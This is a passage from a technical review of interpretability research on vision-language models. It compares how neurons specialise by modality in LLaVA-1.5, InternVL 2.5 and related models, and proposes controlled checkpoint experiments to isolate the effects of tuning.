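| Unknown | 5.7 | 12.8 | +7.1 |
| All four types | 30.8 | 30.5 | −0.3 |
| All except unknown | 25.1 | 17.7 | −7.4 |

LLaVA-1.5 has about 50,000 clear text neurons and 19,000 clear visual neurons, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. In InternVL 2.5, visual neurons outnumber text neurons by about 1.5 to 1, with about 39,000 clear visual neurons and 26,000 clear text neurons. Because InternVL 2.5 has 30% more neurons in total, the gap between the models' visual neurons is larger by count than by percentage.

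The total share of neurons with a clear assignment is almost the same in both models, but it includes neurons clearly labelled as unknown, which aren't tied to either modality. Without them, the total is 17.7% in InternVL 2.5 and 25.1% in LLaVA-1.5. The comparison therefore doesn't support the idea that more training on images makes neurons specialise more clearly.

These differences are far too large to be chance variation among neurons, since the standard error of a 5.4% share of 352,256 neurons is only about 0.04 percentage points. But there is only one model of each kind, so the data can't show how much the shares would vary between training runs of the same model. The two backbones also come from separate pretraining runs, so the table doesn't show that any individual neuron changed from text to visual.

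### Can the training explain it?

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. InternVL 2.5's training puts more emphasis on visual data, and its developers tuned the entire model on instructions.

The second reason separates the models less than it seems to. LLaVA-1.5's developers also trained every weight of the backbone during instruction tuning, so its neurons were as free to change as those of InternVL 2.5. Only InternVL 2.5's developers also trained the vision encoder in that stage. This could affect neuron types, but only indirectly, by changing the visual tokens that the backbone receives and the weights it learns in response.

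The comparison also includes no models with a frozen backbone or low-rank adapters, so it can't show how either approach affects neuron types or whether full tuning affects them more.

The two models differ much more in the amount of training data than in the training regime. LLaVA-1.5's instruction-tuning stage has about 625,000 samples with pictures, containing about 360 million visual tokens. Even if text tokens doubled that total, InternVL 2.5's 44 billion tokens of instruction data would be about 60 times as much. More training could well have changed more neurons, so the first reason is plausible.

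More training on images would explain only part of the table. It could produce more visual neurons, but there is no obvious reason for it to more than double the share of unknown neurons. One might also expect it to produce more multi-modal neurons, since the training data pair pictures with text about them, but InternVL 2.5 has fewer.

### A difference in text responses alone

Adding the clear groups together in pairs shows more directly where the models differ.

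| Combined groups | What their strongest pairs have in common | LLaVA-1.5 7B (%) | InternVL 2.5 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual and multi-modal | Enough visual tokens pass | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Text and unknown | Too few visual tokens pass | 19.9 | 18.4 |
| Text and multi-modal | Enough text tokens pass | 19.7 | 9.1 |
| Visual and unknown | Too few text tokens pass | 11.1 | 21.4 |

The first two rows are similar in both models, while the last two differ by a factor of about two. The clear neurons in InternVL 2.5 pass the image test about as often as those in LLaVA-1.5, but pass the text test much less often.

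This difference alone would change the counts of all four types in the direction that Xu and colleagues observed. A multi-modal neuron that stops passing the test for text becomes a visual neuron, and a text neuron that stops passing it becomes unknown. Visual and unknown neurons would therefore become more common, and multi-modal and text neurons less common, even if every neuron responded to images as before. The extra visual neurons in InternVL 2.5 may not respond to images any more strongly than the multi-modal neurons in LLaVA-1.5 do.

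The combined groups are only a rough guide, because they leave out the 69% of neurons without a clear assignment. A neuron that is visual in half of its strongest pairs and multi-modal in the other half responds to images in all of them, but it is in neither clear group. A better calculation would add each neuron's visual and multi-modal probabilities, then count the neurons whose sum is above 0.8.

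Training could have produced this pattern by weakening the text responses of InternVL 2.5's neurons, but anything else that makes the test for text harder to pass in this model would produce it too. The models differ in several ways that could have this effect.

### What else differs between the two models

| | LLaVA-1.5 7B | InternVL 2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Vicuna v1.5 | InternLM 2.5 |
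| Size of the backbone's vocabulary | 32,000 tokens | About 92,500 tokens |
| Vision encoder | CLIP, frozen | InternViT, trained |
| Visual tokens per picture | 576 | 256 for each tile, with one or more tiles |
| Instruction-tuning data | 665,000 samples | About 44 billion tokens |
| The 23,000 pairs used to classify neurons | Part of the training data | At most a tiny part of the training data |

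The change of backbone is probably the most serious problem. Xu and colleagues use thresholds of 2 for visual tokens and 3 for text tokens and give no separate values for InternVL 2.5. Neurons in one backbone can pass the same threshold more easily than neurons in another, even if they function in nearly the same way.

Suppose a neuron's input to the Swish function is 4 on a certain word. Its recorded activation is 3.9, which passes the threshold for text. A second neuron has gate weights half as large and output weights twice as large. Its recorded activation on the same word is 1.8, which fails both thresholds, but it adds about 90% as much to the layer's output as the first neuron does. If pretraining gave InternLM 2.5 more neurons like the second one, the model would have more unknown neurons before it processed any pictures.

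A fairer comparison would set a separate threshold for each model, such as the value that only 1% of its activations exceed, calculated from equal numbers of visual and text tokens combined. Calculating a separate threshold for each modality would force visual and text activations to exceed their thresholds equally often, which could remove a real difference between them.

Xu and colleagues could run a simpler check on the activations they already recorded. They could lower InternVL 2.5's text threshold until its unknown group is as small as LLaVA-1.5's, then see which types the reassigned neurons receive. If all 7.1% became text neurons, InternVL 2.5 would have 12.7% text neurons, close to LLaVA-1.5's 14.2%. The threshold would then explain most of the apparent loss of text neurons.

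The larger vocabulary could also make the test for text harder to pass, because a pair needs at least three strongly activated text tokens. Suppose a description uses the word "giraffe" once, and one model splits it into three tokens while the other keeps it whole. A neuron that fires on every piece of the word passes in the first model and fails in the second. This effect is probably small, because most common English words are single tokens in both vocabularies, but it would reduce the number of text neurons in InternVL 2.5.

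The choice of samples may favour LLaVA-1.5, because the picture descriptions come from its own instruction-tuning data and it was trained to produce them. If that training strengthened the neurons that respond to phrases typical of these descriptions, LLaVA-1.5 would have more text neurons on this collection than on unfamiliar text. Repeating the classification on new pictures and descriptions would test this.

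The number of visual tokens affects the test for images, but the direction of the effect depends on how the researcher prepares the pictures. InternVL 2.5 can process a picture as a single tile or divide it into several and add a small overview. A picture has 256 visual tokens with one tile and 3,328 with 12 tiles and an overview. An object that covers 1% of the picture would occupy about 3 visual tokens in the first case and 33 in the second, compared to 6 in LLaVA-1.5. Since the rule requires a certain number of visual tokens above the threshold, a neuron that responds to this object might pass with one setting and fail with the other.

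Requiring a fixed fraction of the visual tokens to pass would remove most of this difference, but the encoders would still give the two backbones different information about the same picture. For example, if one encoder represents written signs in detail and the other hardly represents them, a backbone neuron that could respond to signs would appear visual in only one of the models.

These differences don't rule out an effect of tuning. But the preprint includes no two models that differ only in tuning, so it can't show how much of the difference in neuron types comes from tuning.

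### Where the neurons are in InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL

Tuning might also affect which layers contain a model's modality-specific neurons. Fu and colleagues compared three models and found that InstructBLIP differed from the other two. They ranked neurons by their direct contribution to the answer at the last position of the input, using questions with and without a picture.

For text-only questions, the highest-ranked neurons in InstructBLIP were concentrated in the deeper layers. When the question came with a picture, they shifted noticeably towards shallower layers, whether or not the question named the subject of the picture. In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, the highest-ranked neurons were mostly in the deeper layers for all three kinds of question.

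Fu and colleagues attribute the difference between InstructBLIP and LLaVA to their connectors. In their view, InstructBLIP's Q-Former integrates visual information early and intensively, while LLaVA's connector projects it directly into the language space and delays its integration with text until the last stages of processing.

The models' designs don't fit this explanation well. In both InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, the connector places visual tokens in the backbone's input sequence, so the first layer can already combine them with the text. Qwen-VL is a better test because its connector also uses learned query vectors, as InstructBLIP's Q-Former does. If this kind of connector moved the neurons to shallower layers, Qwen-VL should resemble InstructBLIP, but it resembles LLaVA-1.5.

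| Model | Connector | Backbone during training on images | Top neurons for text-only questions | Top neurons for questions with a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former with 32 learned queries | Frozen | Deeper layers | Shallower layers |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Two-layer network | Tuned | Deeper layers | Deeper layers |
| Qwen-VL | One attention layer with 256 learned queries | Tuned | Deeper layers | Deeper layers |

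The frozen backbone fits the pattern better. InstructBLIP is the only one of the three models whose backbone was never trained to process visual tokens. Its connector was trained to produce inputs that made an unchanged language model give the right answer. These inputs may be quite unlike ordinary words and may activate unusual neurons in the early layers. In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, the backbone could adapt so that questions with pictures used the same late layers as questions in text.

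This is still a weak case, because only one of the three models has a frozen backbone. The Q-Former is also larger than Qwen-VL's connector and receives the text of the instruction, and these differences could matter. A LLaVA model saved after the alignment stage would help separate the explanations, because it has LLaVA's connector and a backbone that has not yet trained on images.

A different kind of experiment also provides some evidence about the roles of the connector and the backbone. Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, examined how the information in each layer changes in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and related models. They found that the early layers mainly relate the text to the image, the middle layers combine the image's content with the wording of the question and reason about it, and the last layers prepare the answer. This order stayed the same when the image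 tokenization or the instruction data changed, but the number of layers in each stage varied with the underlying language model.

Yu and Lee's result makes the backbone a more likely cause of differences in layer placement than the connector. InstructBLIP's backbone is an earlier version of Vicuna, built on the original LLaMA instead of LLaMA-2, and Qwen-VL uses a different language model. But Yu and Lee studied what whole layers do, not the types of individual neurons, and their result doesn't establish whether freezing the backbone would produce InstructBLIP's pattern.

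Fu and colleagues' score counts only direct contributions to the answer, so the highest-ranked neurons would be expected to be in deep layers, and they usually are. But early neurons rank highly in InstructBLIP when there is a picture, and this needs an explanation. If any picture would raise their activations, their position is weak evidence of where the model stores knowledge about the subject.

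The results for LLaVA-1.5 are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, who found visual neurons most often in the early and middle layers but measured activations on the visual tokens themselves. The model may well process the picture with neurons in the early and middle layers and produce the answer with others in the deep layers.

### Does the order of editing support the connector explanation?

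Fu and colleagues also cite their editing experiments as support for the connector explanation. They varied the order of editing visual and text neurons, and measured success by averaging six scores, which cover the new answer, reworded questions and whether unrelated answers stayed the same.

In InstructBLIP, editing the visual neurons first gave an average of 75.7, compared to 70.4 when the text neurons were edited first. In LLaVA-1.5, editing the text neurons first was slightly better, at 78.5 compared to 77.0. Fu and colleagues conclude that the Q-Former makes visual information the main route to knowledge in InstructBLIP, while language remains dominant in LLaVA-1.5.

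The separate scores suggest that editing the text neurons first had no lasting effect in InstructBLIP, even though the second step changed a nearly separate set of neurons and should have left the first correction in place. Editing the text neurons and then the visual neurons gave almost the same result as editing only the visual neurons, with all six scores within 0.25 points of each other. Until someone explains why, the effect of the order is weak evidence about the connector.

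In LLaVA-1.5, editing the text neurons first has an advantage mainly because it better preserves unrelated answers. For multimodal questions, editing the visual neurons first produced more correct new answers (93.8% versus 91.1%). It is therefore hard to call either modality dominant.

In tests by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, LLaVA-1.5 also collapsed after far fewer ablations than InstructBLIP. Tuning the backbone might make a model depend on fewer neurons, but these tests don't isolate its effect, because the two models also have different connectors and backbones, and a different ranking was used for each.

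### Results from newer models

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) reports substantial overlap between the most active neurons of multimodal and text-only models during language inference. The models it tests include Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The paper also amplifies selected neurons to find out which concepts they represent and how they influence the output.

It then uses the shared neurons to transfer reasoning ability from a text model to a multimodal one. According to the paper, this improves the multimodal model's performance and preserves its ability to process pictures. The result suggests that a multimodal model can still use neurons that a text model relies on for reasoning.

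The overlap doesn't show whether these neurons kept their types, because the paper doesn't sort them by modality. If a neuron that fires strongly on text in the original language model begins to fire on pictures after image training, it changes from a text neuron to a multi-modal one. It would still be among the most active neurons on text in both models. Neurons that fire strongly on almost every input would also raise the overlap without being important for reasoning.

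In *Unveiling Multimodal Processing*, Wu, Su and colleagues (2025) look for specialisation in groups of neurons instead. They convert ordinary multimodal models into mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into groups called experts and activate only some experts at a time. They then record how often each expert is active on text, images and audio.

Some experts are specific to one modality, and others are shared. Wu and colleagues distinguish shared experts that are often active, which they associate with functions such as basic logic, from rarely active ones that deal with concepts in a particular domain. Neurons described as "shared between modalities" can therefore have very different roles. When they used the activation patterns to decide which experts to prune, the models performed much better than after random pruning, and sometimes matched or outperformed the originals.

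An expert's type can differ from the types of its neurons. An expert could be active on both pictures and text because all of its neurons respond to both, or because half respond to pictures and half to text. The results also depend on how the conversion divides the neurons into experts. To compare the results with the shares in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL 2.5, a researcher would have to classify the individual neurons before the conversion and then count how many of each type ended up in each expert.

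## Following the same neurons through tuning

LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL 2.5 have different backbones, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of tuning. A better comparison would follow the neurons of a single backbone through several kinds of tuning. Tuning changes a neuron's weights but not its position, so a researcher can classify neuron 5,000 in layer 12, for example, before and after tuning and see whether its type has changed.

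### One backbone, several checkpoints

LLaVA-1.5 7B suits this comparison because its training data and components are public. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* notes that combining the connector from the alignment stage with the original Vicuna v1.5 recreates the model as it was just before instruction tuning. A researcher could train new versions from there, using the same 665,000 instruction samples in the same order. At LLaVA's batch size of 128, one pass through the data takes about 5,200 steps.

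| Checkpoint | Connector | Weights of the backbone's neurons | Possible causes of a new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| After alignment | Trained on captions | Vicuna's | None (starting point) |
| After connector-only tuning | Retrained on instructions | Vicuna's | New visual tokens |
| After LoRA | Retrained on instructions | Vicuna's plus a low-rank change | New visual tokens, low-rank changes to the backbone |
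| After full fine-tuning | Retrained on instructions | Free to change | New visual tokens, any changes to the backbone |

The LoRA version needs adapters on the feed-forward matrices and its own learning rate. If LoRA changes fewer labels than full fine-tuning, the model may simply have learned less, so the researcher should compare versions with similar benchmark scores.

The comparison should use the same thresholds and image-text pairs for all versions. The pairs should be new, not Xu and colleagues' selection from LLaVA's training data. The tuned versions would have trained on that selection and the alignment checkpoint would not, and this difference alone could change the labels.

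### Why start after alignment

The original Vicuna has no connector, so it can't process images and has no visual activations to compare with later ones. Adding an untrained connector would only feed it noise. The alignment checkpoint has the same neuron weights as Vicuna, plus a connector that produces visual tokens the model can use.

Some neurons probably respond to pictures even before instruction tuning, like those Schwettmann and colleagues found in a frozen text-only transformer in 2023. A researcher who counts visual neurons only after tuning may therefore credit tuning with many that were already visual.

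A neuron's label can also change even when the backbone stays frozen, because a retrained connector produces different visual tokens. Suppose a neuron's input to the Swish function on a certain image patch is 1.5 with the old connector and 2.5 with the new one. Its activation rises from 1.2 to 2.3 and passes Xu and colleagues' threshold of 2. If this happens on enough patches, a text neuron is relabeled multi-modal although its weights are the same.

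The early layers may be especially sensitive to the connector. In *The Unseen Bias*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured the length (L2 norm) of the vectors that enter the backbone. In LLaVA-1.5, visual tokens have an average length of about 40 when they leave the connector, while text tokens have a length of about 1. The backbone rescales each vector before every attention or feed-forward step, so greater length does not directly make neurons fire more strongly. But the backbone adds the step's result to the original vector, and adding a short vector to a long one hardly changes the long one's direction. If a step adds a vector of length 1 at right angles, a text token of length 1.08 turns by about 43 degrees and a visual token of length 40 by about 1.4 degrees.

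Li and colleagues found that visual tokens change direction more slowly than text tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and three other models. In the early layers of LLaVA-1.5, visual tokens therefore probably still point in nearly the same direction as when they left the connector, so retraining the connector could change activations in all of these layers. Li and colleagues did not study neuron types, however. Length is also not the only factor in how quickly tokens change direction. In Ovis 2.5, which represents pictures with a learned visual vocabulary, visual tokens are about 46 times as long as text tokens but change direction at a similar rate.

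The connector-only version also lets the researcher check their code. Each position in the backbone receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so retraining the connector can't affect activations on text before the picture. Those activations should match the ones at the alignment checkpoint, apart from rounding errors.

In the LoRA and full versions, a neuron's label may change because of the connector, the backbone or both. To separate these causes, the researcher can combine the tuned connector with the original backbone, and the original connector with the tuned backbone, then classify the neurons in both hybrids. Because the combined parts were not trained together, a hybrid may answer questions badly, which would make its labels less informative. Freezing the connector in every version would make the hybrids unnecessary, but it departs from LLaVA's training recipe.

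### Subtracting the changes that occur without tuning

Some labels change merely because the researcher uses different image-text pairs. To estimate how many, the researcher can use two halves of the data:

1. Split the pairs at random into two halves.
2. Classify the neurons of the alignment checkpoint on each half, and count how many change from each label to each other label.
3. Classify the neurons of the tuned model on the second half, and count the changes from the alignment checkpoint's labels on the first half.
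4. Subtract the counts in step 2 from those in step 3.

Both comparisons then involve a switch from the first half to the second, so they contain a similar amount of sampling noise. If the researcher used the same pairs before and after tuning, part of the noise would cancel out, and subtracting the full baseline would hide some real changes.

The table shows invented results for 1,000 neurons. Each cell gives the number of neurons with that label in the tuned model. The number in brackets is how many have that label when the alignment checkpoint is classified again on the second half.

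| Label at the alignment checkpoint, first half | Visual | Text | Multi-modal | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 145 (150) | 5 (5) | 38 (30) | 12 (15) | 200 |
| Text | 10 (5) | 270 (330) | 90 (35) | 30 (30) | 400 |
| Multi-modal | 35 (30) | 25 (35) | 132 (125) | 8 (10) | 200 |
| Unknown | 35 (15) | 28 (30) | 17 (10) | 120 (145) | 200 |

With tuning, 333 of 1,000 labels change, only 83 more than the 250 that change in the baseline without tuning. Text neurons that become multi-modal account for 55 of the excess, since 90 change this way with tuning and 35 without. Another 20 or so are neurons that change from unknown to visual.

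The subtraction doesn't identify which 55 of the 90 neurons changed because of tuning. To claim that a particular neuron changed, the researcher can require it to be a text neuron on both halves before tuning and a multi-modal neuron on both halves afterwards. This rule favours neurons with clear types, so it will miss many real changes among the others.

A neuron can also keep its label while its assignment becomes less clear. If its text share falls from 0.9 to 0.55 and its multi-modal share rises from 0.1 to 0.45, it is still text-prone but no longer clearly assigned. Half the sum of the absolute differences between its old and new shares is 0.35, so the equivalent of 35% of its pairs have moved to another type. The researcher can calculate the same number between the two halves at the alignment checkpoint and subtract it from this one.

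To compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, the researcher would make one such table for each and repeat the training with different data orders. Suppose LoRA produces an excess of 40 neurons that change from text to multimodal, and full fine-tuning produces an excess of 55. If a second run of full fine-tuning gave 38, the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

The studies below provide evidence about what image training changes, though some of it concerns whole layers or learned features rather than neurons. None of them compares neuron types under LoRA and full fine-tuning.

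### Neurons shared by text and multimodal models

In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui and colleagues compare the neurons that multimodal and text-only models use for multi-step problems. They use "neuron" more broadly than Xu and colleagues, to include single channels of the query, key and value matrices in attention as well as feed-forward neurons.

A neuron counts as activated if setting it to zero would change its layer's output by at least a fixed amount on every test input. The inputs were written maths problems for the text models and geometry problems with diagrams for the multimodal models. Each input also contained the model's own solution.

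Cui and colleagues measure overlap as the number of neurons activated in both models divided by the number activated in either.

| Multimodal model | Text model | Shared neurons | Share of the union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4,703 | 74.5 |
| Idefics3-8B | DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B | 5,069 | 71.5 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | Qwen2.5-3B-GRPO | 2,967 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-GRPO | 2,645 | 68.3 |
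| LLaVA-Next-8B | DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B | 5,146 | 48.0 |

The main result is that the models in each pair share more than half of their most activated neurons. The table measures overlap as a share of the union of the two models' lists, and by that measure the result holds for four pairs but not for LLaVA-Next, where the overlap is 48%. If LLaVA-Next and its text model had lists of equal length, though, that overlap would be about 65% of each list.

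The text models in these pairs have had their own additional training in maths or reasoning, so the pairs are not checkpoints from before and after image training. A neuron found in only one list may have changed in either model. The shared neurons are mostly key channels in attention, followed by value channels, so the result provides little evidence about the feed-forward neurons that Xu and colleagues classify.

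To test what the shared neurons do, Cui and colleagues set them to zero in three multimodal models. Every benchmark score fell to zero. Zeroing the same number of random neurons in the same layers and matrices did much less damage. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, the score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, fell from 86.2 to 75.9.

Cui and colleagues conclude that the shared neurons are necessary for inference and specific to it. The scores support the first claim, but if the neurons were specific to inference, scores on simple questions about pictures should have fallen less. Random guessing would also score above zero on multiple-choice science questions, so the models had probably stopped producing usable answers. LLaVA-1.5 breaks down similarly after losing just five neurons.

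In another test, they amplified single neurons and recorded which tokens the model then generated most often. GPT-4o classified 80.4% of the neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B as associated with maths. But the inputs were maths problems, so the model would produce many mathematical tokens even without amplification. Counting the tokens in that case too would show how much amplifying the neurons adds.

Their transfer method, Shared Neuron Low-Rank Fusion (SNRF), copies part of the text model's weights into the multimodal model without further training. For each matrix, it subtracts the multimodal model's weights from the text model's and approximates the difference with a low-rank matrix. It then keeps only the entries that belong to shared neurons and adds a fraction of them to the multimodal model.

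Across the five multimodal models, SNRF raised the solution score on MathVista, a test of maths problems with pictures, by an average of 2.0 points. ScienceQA scores rose by an average of 7.6 points, but nearly all of the gain came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B (22.6 points) and Idefics3 (14.6). The other three models' scores changed by less than one point. POPE scores stayed about the same.

Cui and colleagues also tried three other ways of merging the weights, all limited to the shared neurons. A simple linear merge did better than SNRF on the MathVista solution score in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (44.1 versus 42.1). These comparisons don't show whether using shared neurons matters. Merging into the same number of other neurons would test that.

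### Where instruction tuning matters

*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, by Palacios, Basile and colleagues, examines which layers a model needs to process images and which layers change during instruction tuning. Its experiments cover LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (OneVision), InternVL2 and other models.

In one intervention, the researchers made visual tokens skip a group of layers and prevented text tokens from attending to them there. When visual tokens skipped the first six layers, LLaVA-1.5 7B, OneVision 4B and InternVL2 8B kept over 90% of the performance they gain from the image. When visual tokens skipped five consecutive layers at a time, the loss was greatest around layer 8 in LLaVA, layer 16 in OneVision and layer 12 in InternVL2. On text-only tasks, by contrast, skipping only a few early layers reduced performance to nearly random levels.

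Skipping a layer on visual tokens removes everything its neurons do on those tokens. If the model can do without its first six layers on visual tokens, the visual neurons that Xu and colleagues found in these early layers can't be very important to its answers, even if they are clearly classified as visual.

A second intervention blocked only the attention from text tokens to visual tokens. In OneVision, blocking it in layers 6 to 12 did not affect performance, but skipping the same layers for visual tokens severely reduced it. These layers therefore do useful processing of the image before the model combines it with the text. Ablating visual neurons in these layers, on visual tokens only, would show whether those neurons are responsible for this processing.

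Palacios and colleagues then used probes to find where the models represent the meaning of a picture. They gave the models pictures to classify and, for each picture's internal vector, measured what share of the 30 most similar vectors came from pictures of the same class. The average share peaked at 0.9, in layer 12 of LLaVA, layer 20 of OneVision and layer 16 of InternVL2. In later layers, the vectors clustered by the letter of the correct answer instead.

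They also compared pictures with captions of the same content before and after instruction tuning, using a measure called information imbalance. For each picture, the measure takes the most similar other picture and finds its rank when the captions are compared instead. With rᵢ as this rank for picture i and N as the number of pictures,

Δ = (2 / N²) Σ rᵢ

Δ is close to 0 if pictures and captions have the same nearest neighbours, and about 1 if the two sets are unrelated. The table shows the results for visual tokens and caption tokens in LLaVA-1.5 7B, averaged over both directions of comparison.

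| Layers compared | After alignment | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Middle | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Late | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Tuning brought pictures and captions closer together in the early and middle layers, but in the late layers they were already close after alignment. The measure compares only which samples are near each other, so pictures and captions could have the same neighbours even if they activated entirely different neurons. The change in the middle layers may therefore suggest that they have more multi-modal neurons after tuning, but it doesn't confirm this.

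Finally, Palacios and colleagues restricted instruction tuning to either the middle layers of the backbone or all the other layers. They always trained the connector, and in OneVision they also trained the vision encoder. The scores are percentages of the scores after full fine-tuning.

| Layers tuned | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions | Matching captions to pictures | Captioning | All tasks | Training time |
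|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, layers 6–16 | 98.2 | 100.2 | 101.1 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 86.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, other layers | 92.5 | 95.0 | 95.1 | 97.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| OneVision 4B, layers 8–25 | 101.2 | 99.1 | 100.3 | 98.3 | 100.4 | 75.7 |
| OneVision 4B, other layers | 98.5 | 95.0 | 100.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 79.0 |

Tuning the middle layers alone was about as good as tuning the whole backbone. The advantage of tuning the middle layers over tuning the others was greater on benchmarks where models depend more on the picture (a rank correlation of about 0.5). Tuning only the other layers of LLaVA lowered its score on a text-only common-sense test to 41.9, compared with 60.5 after full fine-tuning and 61.4 after tuning the middle layers. OneVision showed no such loss.

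These results show that a model can perform well without changes to the neuron weights in its outer layers. Full fine-tuning might still change the types of those neurons, but Palacios and colleagues did not test this, since they measured whole layers and did not classify any neurons.

However, the version of LLaVA with tuned middle layers would be a useful addition to the controlled comparison. Its layers 0 to 5 and 17 to 31 keep their original weights and contain about 231,000 neurons, or 66% of the total. Any excess label changes in layers 0 to 5 would have to come from the retrained connector, while those in layers 17 to 31 could also come from the tuned layers before them.

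Palacios and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, whose developers froze the language model's weights during image training. This model reads the image encoder's output through additional cross-attention layers, so its input sequence contains no visual tokens. It kept its full performance (103.5%) with only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 active, compared with 39.5% when only the others were active. The importance of the middle layers therefore does not depend on tuning the language model. Xu and colleagues' method can't find visual neurons in this model because there are no visual tokens to record.

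### Features before and after image training

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) compares LLaMA-3.1-8B with LLaVA-MORE, a multimodal model built on it. The paper tracks features, which are directions in a layer's output vector, rather than single neurons. Many neurons can contribute to a feature, and each of them can also contribute to other features.

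They find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's output from a few active features at a time:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

In this equation, x is the layer's output at one position, f(x) contains the strength of each feature, x̂ is the reconstruction, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Naghashyar and colleagues took autoencoders that other researchers had trained on LLaMA-3.1-8B and continued training them on LLaVA-MORE's activations from 50,000 questions about pictures. Feature 500 in the old autoencoder therefore corresponds to feature 500 in the new one, and the cosine similarity between their directions shows how much the feature has changed.

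Naghashyar and colleagues call a feature "adapted" if it is active on questions with pictures and its cosine similarity is in the lowest 25%. About 5% of more than a million features qualify. This number depends heavily on the cut-off, because a quarter of all features are always in the lowest 25%, even if tuning has changed very little. More training on different data can also rotate a feature. A suitable control would continue training the autoencoder on the original language model's activations for the same questions without the pictures. The resulting rotation would serve as a baseline, as the label changes between two halves of the data do.

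The paper describes the adapted features as preferring visual input, but the researchers used only text tokens to train the autoencoders in this analysis and measure the features' activity. They did so because autoencoders trained on visual tokens gave less accurate reconstructions and rotated strongly in the early layers. The features may still represent visual information that attention has moved into the question's tokens. But a neuron that behaved this way would count as a text neuron under Xu and colleagues' rules, because it fires on text tokens.

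In LLaVA-MORE, removing one adapted feature linked to a spatial relation, such as "above" or "left of", lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 points on spatial questions and by less than one point on general questions about pictures. The researchers tested each feature on questions chosen from those that activated it most strongly, so the drop across all spatial questions would probably be smaller.

A follow-up paper, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026), also applied the method to PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B. With the same cut-off, about 5% of features counted as adapted in LLaVA-MORE, 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5. These models have different backbones and autoencoders, so the differences can't be attributed to their tuning.

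In a more direct test, also from the follow-up, Batra and colleagues removed the same ten spatial features from PaliGemma 2 before and after instruction tuning. Accuracy on the related questions fell by an average of 3.2 points before tuning and 12.3 points after it. They describe this as roughly a threefold increase, although the ratio of the averages is closer to four. Removing the "ahead of" feature lowered accuracy by 10.3 points at both checkpoints, while removing the features for "behind" and "facing" slightly improved accuracy before tuning and reduced it afterwards.

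Part of the increase may come from how they chose the features. They picked the ten whose removal did the most damage in the tuned model, so removing the same ten would probably do less damage in any other checkpoint. Choosing a second set by its effect before tuning would show how much this matters. The earlier checkpoint might also have answered fewer of these yes-or-no questions correctly before any features were removed, leaving less room for its accuracy to fall.

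Batra and colleagues conclude that PaliGemma 2 acquired most of these spatial features in multimodal training rather than inheriting them from the language model. The test can't establish this, because the earlier checkpoint was not the original language model and already had a vision encoder and a connector. The result does suggest that instruction tuning can make a model depend more on features it already has. Similarly, a neuron could keep its type but have a larger effect when removed, so a study of tuning should repeat both the classification and the ablations at each checkpoint.

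Another of their experiments shows why it helps to follow the same units through training. When they trained an autoencoder on LLaVA-MORE from scratch, its features no longer corresponded to those of the language model, so they could select features only by how often each one fired on spatial questions. The top ten fired on every spatial sample, but removing them had almost no effect on accuracy. Neurons keep their indices through tuning, so researchers can directly compare the same neurons before and after.

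A researcher could also connect the two kinds of result by looking for neurons whose rows of W₂ point in nearly the same direction as an adapted feature. Classifying these neurons at both checkpoints would show whether their types changed along with the feature. Their types might stay the same, because tuning can rotate a feature by changing what neurons add to the layer's output, even if they still fire on the same tokens.

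## Using neuron types to decide which weights to tune

Researchers can also assign neuron types before tuning and use them to decide how much each neuron's weights can change. The usual aim is to teach a language model to process images without damaging its ability to process text. Two methods from 2026, NeuPAT and MNAFT, take this approach and reportedly outperform full fine-tuning. Their control experiments show that NeuPAT's results depend on which neurons it protects, but don't establish whether MNAFT's gains depend on its choice of neurons.

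### How image training harms text ability

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuPAT*, measured how much instruction tuning harmed the text performance of Qwen3-4B, a text model to which they had added a vision encoder and a connector. After alignment, they trained all the weights on about 780,000 instruction samples. The model's average score on 11 text benchmarks fell from 48.99 to 43.92, a loss of about 10%. The loss was very uneven. The score fell from 64.6 to 50.4 on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, but by only 0.25 points on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. The paper's introduction gives a much larger loss of 39.8%, which matches the average relative loss on the four benchmarks with the largest declines.

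*Locate-then-Merge* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2025) found that multimodal models built on Llama 3 and Mistral did worse on most text benchmarks than the original language models. Restoring the original language weights sharply reduced the tuned models' accuracy on images, so the tuned weights that harm text ability also help with images.

*Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) provides evidence that images are a large part of why multimodal training damages a model's text ability, though more training of any kind could do damage. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact rules such as a word limit, six released multimodal models scored between 1.8 and 18.7 points below comparable text models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 9.6 points, while a version of the same text model trained further on text alone lost nothing.

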